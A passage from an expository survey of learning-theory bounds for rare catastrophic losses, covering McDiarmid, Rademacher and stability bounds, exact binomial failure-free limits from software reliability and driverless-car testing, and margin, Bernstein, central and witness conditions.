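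Raginsky and Sason's example is equivalent to throwing n balls at random into n boxes and counting the empty ones. The expected number is close to n/e, or about 37% of the boxes. Moving one ball changes the count by at most 1, so every cᵢ is 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, the count for a million balls is within about 2,000 of 368,000, except with probability below 0.0007. Hoeffding's inequality would not apply, because whether one box is empty affects the others and the count is therefore not a sum of independent terms.

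For the average of n losses, replacing one case changes the average by at most B/n. The sum of the squares is then n × (B/n)² = B²/n, and the bound becomes exp(−2nε²/B²), which is Hoeffding's bound. McDiarmid's inequality is more general, but for the average loss it depends on the range B in the same way.

Its condition also covers every possible replacement, even very unlikely ones. In the worked example, 99,999,999 out of 100 million replacement cases would change the average of an ordinary sample by at most 1/n. The remaining case would change it by 1,000,000/n, so each cᵢ must be 1,000,000/n. Kutin and Niyogi use an extension that allows such rare exceptions.

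### The range in the Rademacher bound

McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far f is likely to be from its expectation, but it doesn't bound the expectation itself. Proofs in learning theory that use it therefore need a separate bound on the expectation, and the range of the loss can affect both bounds.

Let f be the largest amount by which the risk of any model in the class exceeds its empirical risk. Replacing one case changes each model's empirical risk by at most B/n, so f also changes by at most B/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, f therefore exceeds its expectation by at most B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

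To limit the expectation, theorists use the Rademacher complexity. Flip a fair coin for each sampled case and give its loss a plus or minus sign accordingly. Then find the model in the class whose signed losses have the highest average. The Rademacher complexity is the expectation of that highest average over the coins and the sample, and it measures how well the class can fit pure noise. An argument with an imaginary second sample shows that the expectation of f is at most twice this complexity. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

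risk ≤ empirical risk + 2 × (Rademacher complexity) + B √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term, the confidence term, contains B explicitly. The complexity also scales with B, because multiplying every loss by B multiplies the signed averages by B. For a finite class, the complexity is at most B√(ln|H|/(2n)), so the formula's margin is up to about twice that of the finite-class bound. For a single model, the complexity is zero and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's bound.

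In practice, people often estimate the complexity from the sample itself. If the sample contains no catastrophes, all its losses lie between 0 and 1, and the estimate is the same as if B were 1. The bound still depends on B, because the estimate could be wrong and allowing for that takes another application of McDiarmid's inequality. The confidence term becomes 3B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). In the worked example this is about 4,100 at a million episodes, compared with 1,224 for Hoeffding's bound on a fixed model.

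### The range in stability bounds

Uniform convergence bounds hold for every model in the class, including those the algorithm would never choose. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) studied the algorithm instead in *Stability and Generalization*. An algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one case from any possible sample changes the resulting model's loss on any case by at most β.

Their proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to the gap between the risk and the empirical risk of the model that the algorithm produces. Replacing one case in the sample amounts to removing it and adding another, so the risk changes by at most 2β. The empirical risk changes by at most 2β + B/n, where B/n allows for the replaced case itself. The gap therefore changes by at most 4β + B/n. Its expectation is at most 2β, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

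risk ≤ empirical risk + 2β + (4nβ + B) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The bound does not depend on the size of the class, and it is useful when β shrinks as 1/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that β shrinks at this rate for several methods that penalize complicated models.

An algorithm that ignores its sample and always returns the same model has β = 0, so the bound's margin reduces to Hoeffding's, with the full B. Bousquet and Elisseeff also bound the average squared gap, and note that the B²/(2n) term in this bound is unavoidable even for a very stable algorithm.

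The range can also make β larger. One of the paper's examples is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to many models, with a penalty of weight λ for moving away from its starting probabilities. Its β is at most B²/(λn). With B = 1 and λ = 1, the bound requires about 3,800 samples for the usual ε and δ. With B = 1,000,000, it requires 3.7 × 10¹⁵ if the developer also raises λ to 1,000,000, and 2.4 × 10²⁷ if λ stays at 1. If λ stays at 1, the penalty has almost no influence when losses can reach a million, so a single sample can change the result a great deal.

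Losses that jump between values cause a further problem. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that, for an algorithm that gives yes-or-no answers under the zero-one loss, β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same rule. They get around this by using a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. A catastrophe that either happens or doesn't creates the same problem on a larger scale. If removing one training case can ever decide whether the system causes a catastrophe in some situation, β is about 1,000,000. A gradual loss would help only if its slope were gentle, and a loss that rises to 1,000,000 over a narrow interval is steep.

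In the 2002 bound, β is multiplied by a factor that grows with √n and is about 4,900 at a million samples and 95% confidence. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, replaced that factor with logarithmic ones, so the bound became useful for much less stable algorithms. They assume a loss between 0 and 1. For a general loss, their other term, which reflects chance variation in the sample, is still proportional to B/√n.

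Refinements since 2020 have reduced the logarithmic factors, but they cannot remove the B/√n term without further assumptions about the loss. An algorithm that always returns the same model is perfectly stable, but if that model's loss is 0 or B with equal probability, its empirical risk still varies by about B/√n from sample to sample.

### Why a bounded loss seemed harmless

By 2002, researchers generally treated a bounded loss as a convention. Haussler had noted that with finitely many outcomes and actions, adding a constant always puts the loss between 0 and some upper bound, and that most measurements have a limited range anyway. Kutin and Niyogi require an upper bound in their definition of cost. When Bousquet and Elisseeff apply their theorem to regression, they bound the loss with a short lemma just before stating the result.

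They had good reasons. The theorists mostly wanted to know how the required sample grows with the complexity of the class, and for that purpose B is a constant. Few people used the formulas to choose an actual sample size. Haussler considered his own bounds too crude for this and expected a held-out test set to work better in practice. In the zero-one case, the main one since Vapnik and Chervonenkis, B is 1, so the range and the margin are on a similar scale, and an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of B.

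That is no longer true when one outcome has a far larger loss than the rest. Rescaling every loss to lie between 0 and 1 does not help, because the margin shrinks by the same factor. In the worked example, it falls from 0.1 to 10⁻⁷, and Hoeffding's inequality requires as many episodes as before.

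## 1993–2005: Exact bounds for failures that were never observed

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and railways counted failures and calculated what the count implied about the failure rate. For a rare catastrophe, this works better than Hoeffding's inequality, which they rarely used. In the worked example, it reduces the required sample from 1.5 × 10¹⁴ episodes to 30 million, and a short proof shows that every valid method needs at least that many. The engineers still concluded that the tests they needed would take far too long.

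### Why testing could not certify life-critical software

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a tester would have to run such software to see it fail. NASA's usual target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Software that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

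A single failure is also weak evidence. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of rejecting software that meets the target, a test that ends at the first failure would pass software ten times worse than the target more than half the time. Continuing to the third failure cuts that chance to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies under test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to the same conclusion by a different calculation. Their examples include a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft and 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor on urban trains. Even at the aircraft limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They argued that an observer who starts with no opinion about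 the software and watches it run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for as long again. To give even odds of surviving another 10⁹ hours, the observer must therefore have seen 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

Engineers proposed several ways to avoid such tests, and each one replaces data with an assumption. A reliability growth model, for example, extrapolates from the bugs that programmers have already found and fixed. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the model, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

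Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Measuring how often versions fail together, when the rate must be very low, takes as long as testing the whole system.

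A developer's track record gives only a little assurance about its next product. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has produced n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

In these papers, "infeasible" applies only to particular systems, and Butler and Finelli state the exception. Because the target is set per hour of use, a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly needs far less test time. If a controller handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing would be 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli considered the exception irrelevant to flight control, but it matters for any software that a tester can run in many copies at high speed.

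In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible. In such tests, doubts about the test equipment and the method for deciding which outputs count as failures matter more than the sample size. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Other readers had used their argument to defend certification without any numbers, which was close to the opposite of what they wanted. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging elsewhere how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

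### The exact binomial bound

The statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson had published the tool for such calculations in 1934. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with the same unknown probability p. The probability of seeing k failures or fewer is the binomial tail,

P(at most k failures) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. This probability falls as p rises. Having observed k failures, the tester looks for the value of p at which it has fallen to exactly δ, and reports that value as the upper limit. John Langford later called this step binomial tail inversion.

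The reported limit is below the true p only when the probability of seeing k or fewer failures, calculated at the true p, is less than δ. If k₀ is the largest count for which this holds, the limit is too low only when the count is k₀ or lower, which happens with probability less than δ. The argument uses no approximation, so it holds for any sample size.

With no failures, the tail is just (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to δ gives

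p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n), which is about ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a system completes 1,000 trials without failing, its failure probability is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. For the software that Butler and Finelli considered, the rule requires 3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, or about 3.4 million years of running a single copy.

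One failure raises the limit from 3.00/n to 4.74/n, and two raise it to 6.30/n. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, observed such jumps when they applied the method to harmful outputs from a language model. They use the two-sided form, which divides δ equally between an upper and a lower limit and gives 3.69/n at 95% confidence when the sample has no failures. A tester who only needs to know that failures are rare can assign all of δ to the upper limit and get 3.00/n.

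The tester in the worked example must show that p is at most 10⁻⁷, and can decide in advance how many catastrophes to allow in the test.

| Catastrophes tolerated | Upper limit on p | Episodes needed | Chance that a system with p = 10⁻⁸ passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3.00 × 10⁷ | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4.74 × 10⁷ | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6.30 × 10⁷ | 97% |

In every row, a system with p = 10⁻⁷ has a 5% chance of passing. The longer tests are less likely to fail a good system, which the shortest test fails a quarter of the time. But the tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose the tester plans for 30 million episodes, sees one catastrophe, and then extends the test to 47.4 million to try to pass on the second row. This gives a system with p = 10⁻⁷ a second way to pass and raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

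### The failure-free limit

No method can get a tighter bound than 3/n from a failure-free sample unless the tester assumes something more about the system.

Suppose a method gives an upper limit L smaller than 1 − δ^(1/n) after n trials with no failure. Consider a system whose failure probability p lies between L and 1 − δ^(1/n). It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is more than δ because p is less than 1 − δ^(1/n). Whenever this happens, the method gives the limit L, which is less than p. The method is therefore wrong about this system with probability greater than δ, so it is not valid.

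If every catastrophe costs B, multiplying by B gives the failure-free limit on the risk from catastrophes:

B(1 − δ^(1/n)), or about B ln(1/δ)/n.

The same proof applies to any method that is supposed to work for all losses between 0 and B, because the system in the proof has such a loss. Whatever statistic the method computes, such as an average or a variance, a failure-free sample gives it only zeros.

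*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) uses an equivalent bound for robots and notes that it is known to be the best possible among methods that add no randomness. Methods that draw an extra random number can be wrong with probability exactly δ, whereas the Clopper–Pearson limit is usually wrong slightly less often. After a failure-free sample, a randomized method sometimes reports a limit below 3/n, but at δ = 0.05 it reports exactly zero for one failure-free sample in twenty, which would be hard to justify in safety engineering.

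The tester needs about B ln(1/δ)/ε episodes to bring the limit down to ε. In the worked example this is 1,000,000 × 3.00/0.1, or 3.0 × 10⁷. Hoeffding's inequality requires B/(2ε) times as many, which here is five million times as many. The sample must therefore grow in proportion to B, but the second factor of B in Hoeffding's formula is avoidable. A million episodes with no catastrophe give a limit of 3.0 on the risk from catastrophes, which is still thirty times what the tester can accept. Hoeffding's margin for the same number of episodes is 1,224.

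Maurer's one-sided inequality needed only six million episodes because it assumed a known second moment, and the proof allows that kind of exception. A tester with outside knowledge, such as a trustworthy prior opinion about p, can justify a smaller limit. According to the infeasibility papers, such knowledge is hard to get. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is prepared to test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the system meets that target before testing starts.

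### The kl bound

The binomial tail has no simple formula for its inverse, and it applies only to losses with two values. The kl bound is nearly as tight, has a short proof and extends to other losses. It also shows where Hoeffding's inequality loses the factor of five million.

Take a loss that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let q be a failure rate below p. As in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, apply Markov's inequality to an exponential, this time of −λ times the number of failures. The probability that the sample's failure rate is q or lower is then at most

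[(1 − p + p e^(−λ)) e^(λq)]ⁿ for any positive λ.

Hoeffding's proof would now replace the bracket with something simpler. Here the bracket stays as it is, and calculus gives the best λ, the one for which e^(−λ) = q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)). Substituting it leaves

P(failure rate in the sample ≤ q) ≤ exp(−n kl(q‖p)), where
kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, kl(q‖p), measures how poorly a failure probability of p explains an observed failure rate of q. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true failure probability is no larger than the largest p for which kl(q‖p) is at most ln(1/δ)/n. A computer can find this p in a few steps by repeatedly halving an interval.

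With no failures, q is 0 and kl(0‖p) is ln(1/(1 − p)). Setting this equal to ln(1/δ)/n gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n), the same as the exact limit. Markov's inequality is usually loose, but it is exact here because the best λ is infinite. The exponential then becomes 1 for a failure-free sample and 0 for any other, so its expectation is the probability of a failure-free sample. With δ = 0.05 and a large sample, the kl limit after one failure is 5.74/n and the exact limit is 4.74/n. After two failures, they are 7.69/n and 6.30/n.

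Hoeffding's bound follows from the kl bound by way of Pinsker's inequality, which for two-valued losses states that

kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)².

Replacing the divergence with the smaller quantity on the right gives p ≤ q + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is Hoeffding's inequality for B = 1. Seldin points out that the kl bound is therefore never worse than Hoeffding's. Pinsker's inequality holds because the curvature of the divergence, as q varies, is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is never less than 4. The curvature is close to 4 when failures happen about half the time, but it is far larger when q is near zero. Pinsker's inequality uses 4 everywhere, so it is very loose for rare failures. With q = 0 and p = 10⁻⁷, the divergence is 10⁻⁷ and Pinsker's replacement is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The divergence is five million times larger, the same factor by which Hoeffding's sample size exceeds the failure-free limit.

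A gentler simplification keeps most of the benefit. When p is larger than q, the divergence is at least (p − q)²/(2p), and Seldin derives from this the limit

p ≤ q + √(2q ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n.

With no failures, only the last term remains, and it is twice the exact limit. In the worked example it gives 60 million episodes, the same as the version of Maurer's bound that doesn't require a known second moment.

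### From yes/no losses to any loss up to B

The proof of the kl bound uses the loss only through the expectation of e^(−λX). If X can take any value between 0 and 1, the straight-line step from Hoeffding's lemma shows that this expectation is at most 1 − p + p e^(−λ), where p is now the expected loss. This is the bracketed expression from the yes/no case, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. For a loss between 0 and B, the tester divides every loss by B, applies the bound, and multiplies the result by B.

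The extension is valid but can be loose, because it treats every loss as if it were a yes/no loss with the same average. Suppose ordinary episodes in the worked example have an average loss of 0.3, and 30 million of them pass without a catastrophe. The losses add up to nine million. The kl bound treats this total the same as nine catastrophes with a loss of a million each, so it puts the risk below about 0.62. That is 0.32 above the observed average, and the tester wanted a margin of 0.1. Seldin notes that the kl bound cannot exploit a small variance when the loss takes intermediate values. Splitting the loss into an ordinary part and a catastrophe part, and bounding each separately, avoids the problem.

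### Langford's test-set bound

In 2005 John Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* brought the exact binomial calculation into machine learning as a practical tool. The developer trains a classifier on some of the data and sets the rest aside as a test set. Because the classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the test set, its number of test errors follows a binomial distribution. This holds for any classifier and any source of cases, as long as the test cases are drawn independently from that source. Binomial tail inversion then gives an upper limit on the true error rate.

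For a classifier that makes 10 errors on 1,000 test cases, the exact upper limit on the true error rate at 95% confidence is 1.7%. The kl bound gives 2.0%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.9%. Seldin describes the gain from using the binomial distribution directly instead of the kl bound as minor. The popular shortcut of adding a couple of standard deviations to the observed error rate does much worse when errors are rare. If the classifier makes no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the reported limit is also zero.

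Cases held out for a test set can't be used for training. A developer can instead use the training data to bound the model's error, applying a union bound over all the models that training could have chosen. For the class of models that 10⁶ bits can describe, a failure-free sample then has to contain B(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε cases, or about 6.9 × 10¹² in the worked example. This is an eighth of what Haussler's bound requires and a five-millionth of what the Hoeffding version requires. Later PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover a weighted mixture of models, also rely on the kl divergence and include a similar but often smaller term for the choice among models.

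### Driving as a test of the reasoning

For road deaths, the target rate is known and the trials are easy to count. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free calculation to driverless cars. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

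A fleet as safe as human drivers would pass this test only 5% of the time, because it would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74%. Showing that a fleet is only slightly safer than human drivers would take a far longer test.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. If no one had died in a crash involving its cars, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would drive that far without a death about a quarter of the time. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Counting that death raises the bound to at least 3.7 per 100 million miles.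 Excluding it would make the comparison unfair, because national statistics include such deaths regardless of fault.

Less severe events are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, for which 3.9 million failure-free miles are enough. A driverless fleet can establish its injury rate long before its death rate. Inferring the death rate from the injury rate requires the ratio between the two to be the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. The ratio may differ because a computer doesn't get drunk or fall asleep, and it may make mistakes that no human driver would.

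## 1999–2020: Margin and Bernstein conditions for faster learning

The failure-free limit shrinks as 1/n, much faster than Hoeffding's 1/√n, but it applies only when the sample contains no catastrophe. Between 1999 and 2020, learning theorists found conditions under which a developer who picks the best-scoring model from a class is also guaranteed a rate near 1/n, even if every model in the class makes mistakes. These conditions hold for rare catastrophes, but with a constant of at least B.

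### Excess risk

A model's excess risk is its risk minus the risk of f\*, the best model in the class. On a single case, the excess loss X is the model's loss minus the loss of f\*. X is negative on cases where the model does better than f\*, but the expectation of X is the excess risk, which is never negative.

Excess risk can shrink quickly because the losses that the two models share cancel. Suppose two programs for reading handwriting both fail on the same illegible 5% of digits, and their losses differ on one digit in a thousand. Each program's loss has a variance of about 0.05, but the difference X between their losses has E[X²] of only 0.001. A sample therefore gives a much more precise estimate of the difference between the programs' error rates than of either error rate alone.

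Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds*, show the same effect for estimating the mean of a normally distributed quantity, with squared error as the loss. The loss stays equally noisy however large the sample, so a standard bound based on it shrinks only as 1/√n. The excess loss becomes less noisy as the estimate approaches the true mean, so the same bound applied to it shrinks as 1/n, which is the true rate.

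Vapnik and Chervonenkis distinguished the two rates in a 1974 book, according to *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015). If some model in the class never errs, the excess risk shrinks as 1/n. Otherwise, the best bound that holds for every data distribution shrinks as 1/√n. The 1999–2020 work studied distributions between the error-free case and the worst case.

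A model with a small excess risk can still be dangerous. If every model in the class is equally dangerous and otherwise alike, each has an excess risk of zero.

### The margin condition

Some cases have no certain answer. If 70% of patients with the same symptoms have a disease, the best classifier answers "yes" for all of them and is wrong 30% of the time. If the figure is 50.1%, it takes a very large sample to show which answer is better. The margin of a case is the distance between the probability of "yes" and 50%.

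In 1999 Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov showed that the excess risk can shrink faster than 1/√n if few cases have a small margin. Tsybakov's 2004 version of this condition requires the share of cases with a margin below t to be at most proportional to t^q for some positive q, and a larger q gives a faster rate. In 2006 Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec studied the strictest version, in which the more likely answer always has a probability of at least (1 + h)/2 for some fixed h above zero.

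The strict version shows why the condition helps. Wherever a classifier disagrees with the best one, it gives the less likely answer, which adds at least h to its expected loss on that case. The excess risk is therefore at least h times the probability of disagreement. Under the zero-one loss, X² is 1 when the two classifiers disagree and 0 otherwise, so

E[X²] ≤ E[X]/h.

If the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 60%, h is 0.2 and E[X²] is at most five times the excess risk. A classifier that is nearly as good as the best one must then agree with it on almost all inputs, so X has little variance. This reasoning fails if h is zero. For example, when predicting a fair coin, "always heads" and "always tails" have the same risk but disagree on every flip.

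### The Bernstein condition and its rate

Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson showed in 2006 that the relation between E[X²] and E[X] is enough for a fast rate with any bounded loss, even if the class lacks the best possible classifier. They named it the Bernstein condition. For some constant C and some exponent β between 0 and 1, every model in the class must satisfy

E[X²] ≤ C (E[X])^β.

Tsybakov's exponent q corresponds to β = q/(1 + q), and the strict margin condition corresponds to β = 1 with C = 1/h. Every bounded loss satisfies the condition with β = 0 and C = B², so that case adds no information.

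For a finite class H, the rate follows from Bernstein's inequality, the 1920s bound whose main term depends on the variance. Let μ be the excess risk of the model with the lowest empirical risk. Its average excess loss on the sample is zero or less, because f\* was also a candidate and did not score better. The sample average is therefore at least μ below its expectation. Giving each model a failure probability of δ/|H| limits how far below it can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out the range term for the moment,

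μ ≤ √(2σ² ln(|H|/δ)/n).

The variance σ² is at most E[X²], which is at most Cμ^β. Substituting this puts μ on both sides, and solving for it gives

μ ≤ (2C ln(|H|/δ)/n)^(1/(2−β)).

A small excess risk implies a small variance, which implies an even smaller excess risk. The rate is 1/√n when β = 0, n^(−2/3) when β = 1/2, and 1/n when β = 1. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) derives the 1/n rate in the same way, but warns that very rich classes generally cannot reach it, because controlling all their models at once adds further terms.

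If the range term is included, μ is at most the larger of (8C ln(|H|/δ)/n)^(1/(2−β)) and 4B ln(|H|/δ)/(3n). For 500 classifiers with h = 0.2, 100,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the excess risk is at most 0.0037, compared with 0.0136 from Hoeffding's inequality. With a hundred times as many cases, the two bounds are 0.000037 and 0.0014.

The condition can also hold because of the shape of the risk. Suppose that moving a model's parameters a distance d away from their best values changes the loss on any one case by at most Sd and raises the risk by at least λd². Then E[X²] is at most S²d², E[X] is at least λd², and the condition holds with β = 1 and C = S²/λ. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) derives a constant of this form for a method of fine-tuning large models, and stresses that the curvature λ is needed as well as a bounded loss with a limited slope. A rare catastrophe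 can make C large, because S has to cover the steepest slope on any single case, while λ describes an average, to which one case in a hundred million contributes little.

A Bernstein condition that holds on average over all users also does not guarantee a fast rate for each group of users. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves a fast rate for each group that satisfies the condition on its own, while the other groups keep the slow rate.

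### Why C equals B for a rare catastrophe

Suppose f\* never causes a catastrophe, and another model matches it except that, with probability p, it causes one that costs B. The excess loss X is then B with probability p and 0 otherwise, so

E[X²] = pB² = B × pB = B·E[X].

The Bernstein condition holds with the best possible exponent, β = 1, and with C = B. The two sides are equal, so C can't be smaller. With a smaller β, C must be B^(2−β) to cover every p, and the bound becomes B(2 ln(|H|/δ)/n)^(1/(2−β)), which is still proportional to B and shrinks more slowly as n grows.

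Maurer's one-sided inequality has no range term, so combining it with the same relation gives a bound here of 2B ln(|H|/δ)/n. With this bound, choosing among 500 models in the worked example takes about 184 million episodes, three times as many as for a single model. Hoeffding's inequality would require 4.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes.

C must be larger than B if f\* sometimes fails on cases where the other model doesn't. Suppose f\* causes a catastrophe with probability p\* and the other model with a higher probability p, always on different cases. Then E[X²] is (p + p\*)B² and E[X] is (p − p\*)B, so C must be at least B(p + p\*)/(p − p\*). This is 3B if p is twice p\*, and 21B if p is only 10% higher than p\*. If f\* fails only on cases where the other model also fails, the shared catastrophes cancel and C is B.

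Recent extensions depend on B in the same way. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) covers data that arrive in rounds. Its bound contains the factor 8(C + b/6)/n, where b is the largest possible excess loss. For a rare catastrophe, C and b both equal B, so the factor is 28B/(3n).

### The central condition

X² is large when a model does much worse than f\* and also when it does much better, but only the second can mislead a developer. Van Erven and colleagues therefore proposed a one-sided requirement, the central condition. For some positive η, every model in the class must satisfy

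E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ 1.

For independent cases the expectations multiply, so the same limit holds for the total excess loss on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a model beats f\* by a total of T or more is therefore at most exp(−ηT) for any sample size. Van Erven and colleagues proved that, for bounded losses, the central condition is equivalent to the Bernstein condition with β = 1, and that η is roughly proportional to 1/C.

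The two conditions can differ when losses are unbounded. One of the paper's examples is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, where every real number is a candidate. The sample mean has an excess risk of 1/(2n), and the central condition holds with η = 1. The Bernstein condition fails for every C because candidates far from the true mean have enormous values of X², even though a sample rules out those candidates most easily. Conversely, the central condition fails if the probability that f\* does worse than a rival by a given margin falls more slowly than exponentially as the margin grows, but the Bernstein condition may still hold.

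For the rare catastrophe, E[exp(−ηX)] is 1 − p + p·exp(−ηB), which is below 1 for every positive η, however large B is. This does not remove B from the final bound. What the condition helps to limit directly is the annealed excess risk,

−(1/η) ln E[exp(−ηX)],

which is never larger than the true excess risk and can be much smaller. With η = 1 and p = 10⁻⁸, it is about 10⁻⁸, while the true excess risk is 0.01. The exponential hardly distinguishes a loss of 20 from a loss of 1,000,000, since exp(−X) is practically zero for both.

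B can also limit η when a dangerous shortcut lowers the loss in ordinary episodes, which is usually why it is tempting. Suppose B = 10⁶ and a model's loss is 0.05 lower than that of f\* in ordinary episodes, but it causes a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁷. Catastrophes add 0.1 to its risk, so its excess risk is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The largest η that satisfies the central condition is then about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.6/B, and it falls towards zero as the reduction in ordinary loss approaches 0.1.

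### The witness condition

In *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016, journal version 2020), Grünwald and Mehta identified what is needed to bound the true excess risk using the annealed excess risk. In their example, f\* always has a loss of 1. A rival has a loss of 0, except that with probability 1/j its loss is 2j, so its risk is 2. If j is a million, the rival has zero loss on every case in a sample of 1,000 about 99.9% of the time, and the developer then picks it over f\*.

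Their witness condition excludes such rivals. For some threshold u and some share c between 0 and 1, every model must satisfy

E[X · 1{X ≤ u}] ≥ c·E[X],

where 1{X ≤ u} is 1 if the excess loss is at most u and 0 otherwise. In words, at least a share c of the excess risk must come from cases where the excess loss is no larger than u. If the central condition holds with parameter η̄, then for any smaller η the true excess risk is at most

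(1/c) × (ηu + 1)/(1 − η/η̄)

times the annealed one. For large u, the factor grows in proportion to u/c.

A rare catastrophe violates the witness condition for every u below B. All of the excess risk comes from cases where X equals B, so the left-hand side is zero. Raising u to B satisfies the condition with c = 1, but with η̄ = 1 and η = 1/2 the factor is then about 1,000,000. For a finite class, Grünwald and Mehta's theorem limits the excess risk to 2(B + 1/η) ln(|H|/δ)/n when η is half of η̄. If no model ever beats f\* on any case, η̄ and η can be as large as the theorist likes, and the best version of the bound approaches

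B ln(|H|/δ)/n.

For a single model, this is the failure-free limit. No valid method can improve on it without further assumptions, so the B in the constant is not a weakness of the proof.

The condition does help if dangerous models also perform slightly worse in ordinary episodes. Suppose a model has an excess risk of 0.001 from ordinary episodes and 0.1 from catastrophes. With u = 1, the share c is about 0.01, and the factor is about 300 instead of a million. But the developer has to assume that every dangerous model in the class performs worse in ordinary episodes, and a model that behaves perfectly until it fails would violate this assumption. The developer cannot confirm the assumption from a sample without failures.

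Grünwald and Mehta also show that large losses are sometimes harmless. In one example, a model predicts a number Y, its predictions never exceed r in size, and the loss is the squared error. If the expected square of Y is at most M in every situation, and averaging models cannot beat the best one, the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and C = 8(√M + r)², a formula that does not include the largest possible loss. If Y is 1,000,000 with probability 10⁻⁸ in every situation and otherwise 0, M is 10,000, and with r = 1, C is about 82,000. But if one rare kind of situation always leads to Y = 1,000,000, M must be 10¹², because the limit has to hold in that situation too, and C is about 8 × 10¹².

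Wu and colleagues' *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) combines the central and witness conditions into one that has to hold only on average over the models the learning algorithm returns, not for every model. The resulting constant is c(1 − η′/η)/(η′u + 1), where η is now the central parameter and η′ is a smaller number. The bound is divided by this constant, so a threshold of u = B still multiplies the bound by about B.

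Averaging over training runs can allow a much lower threshold. Suppose one run in a hundred returns a model with an excess risk of 0.1 from catastrophes, and the rest return a harmless model with an ordinary excess risk of 0.01. With u = 1, the average share c is about 0.9. But the resulting bound limits only the average excess risk over many runs, so a developer who trains once and deploys the result may have the dangerous model.

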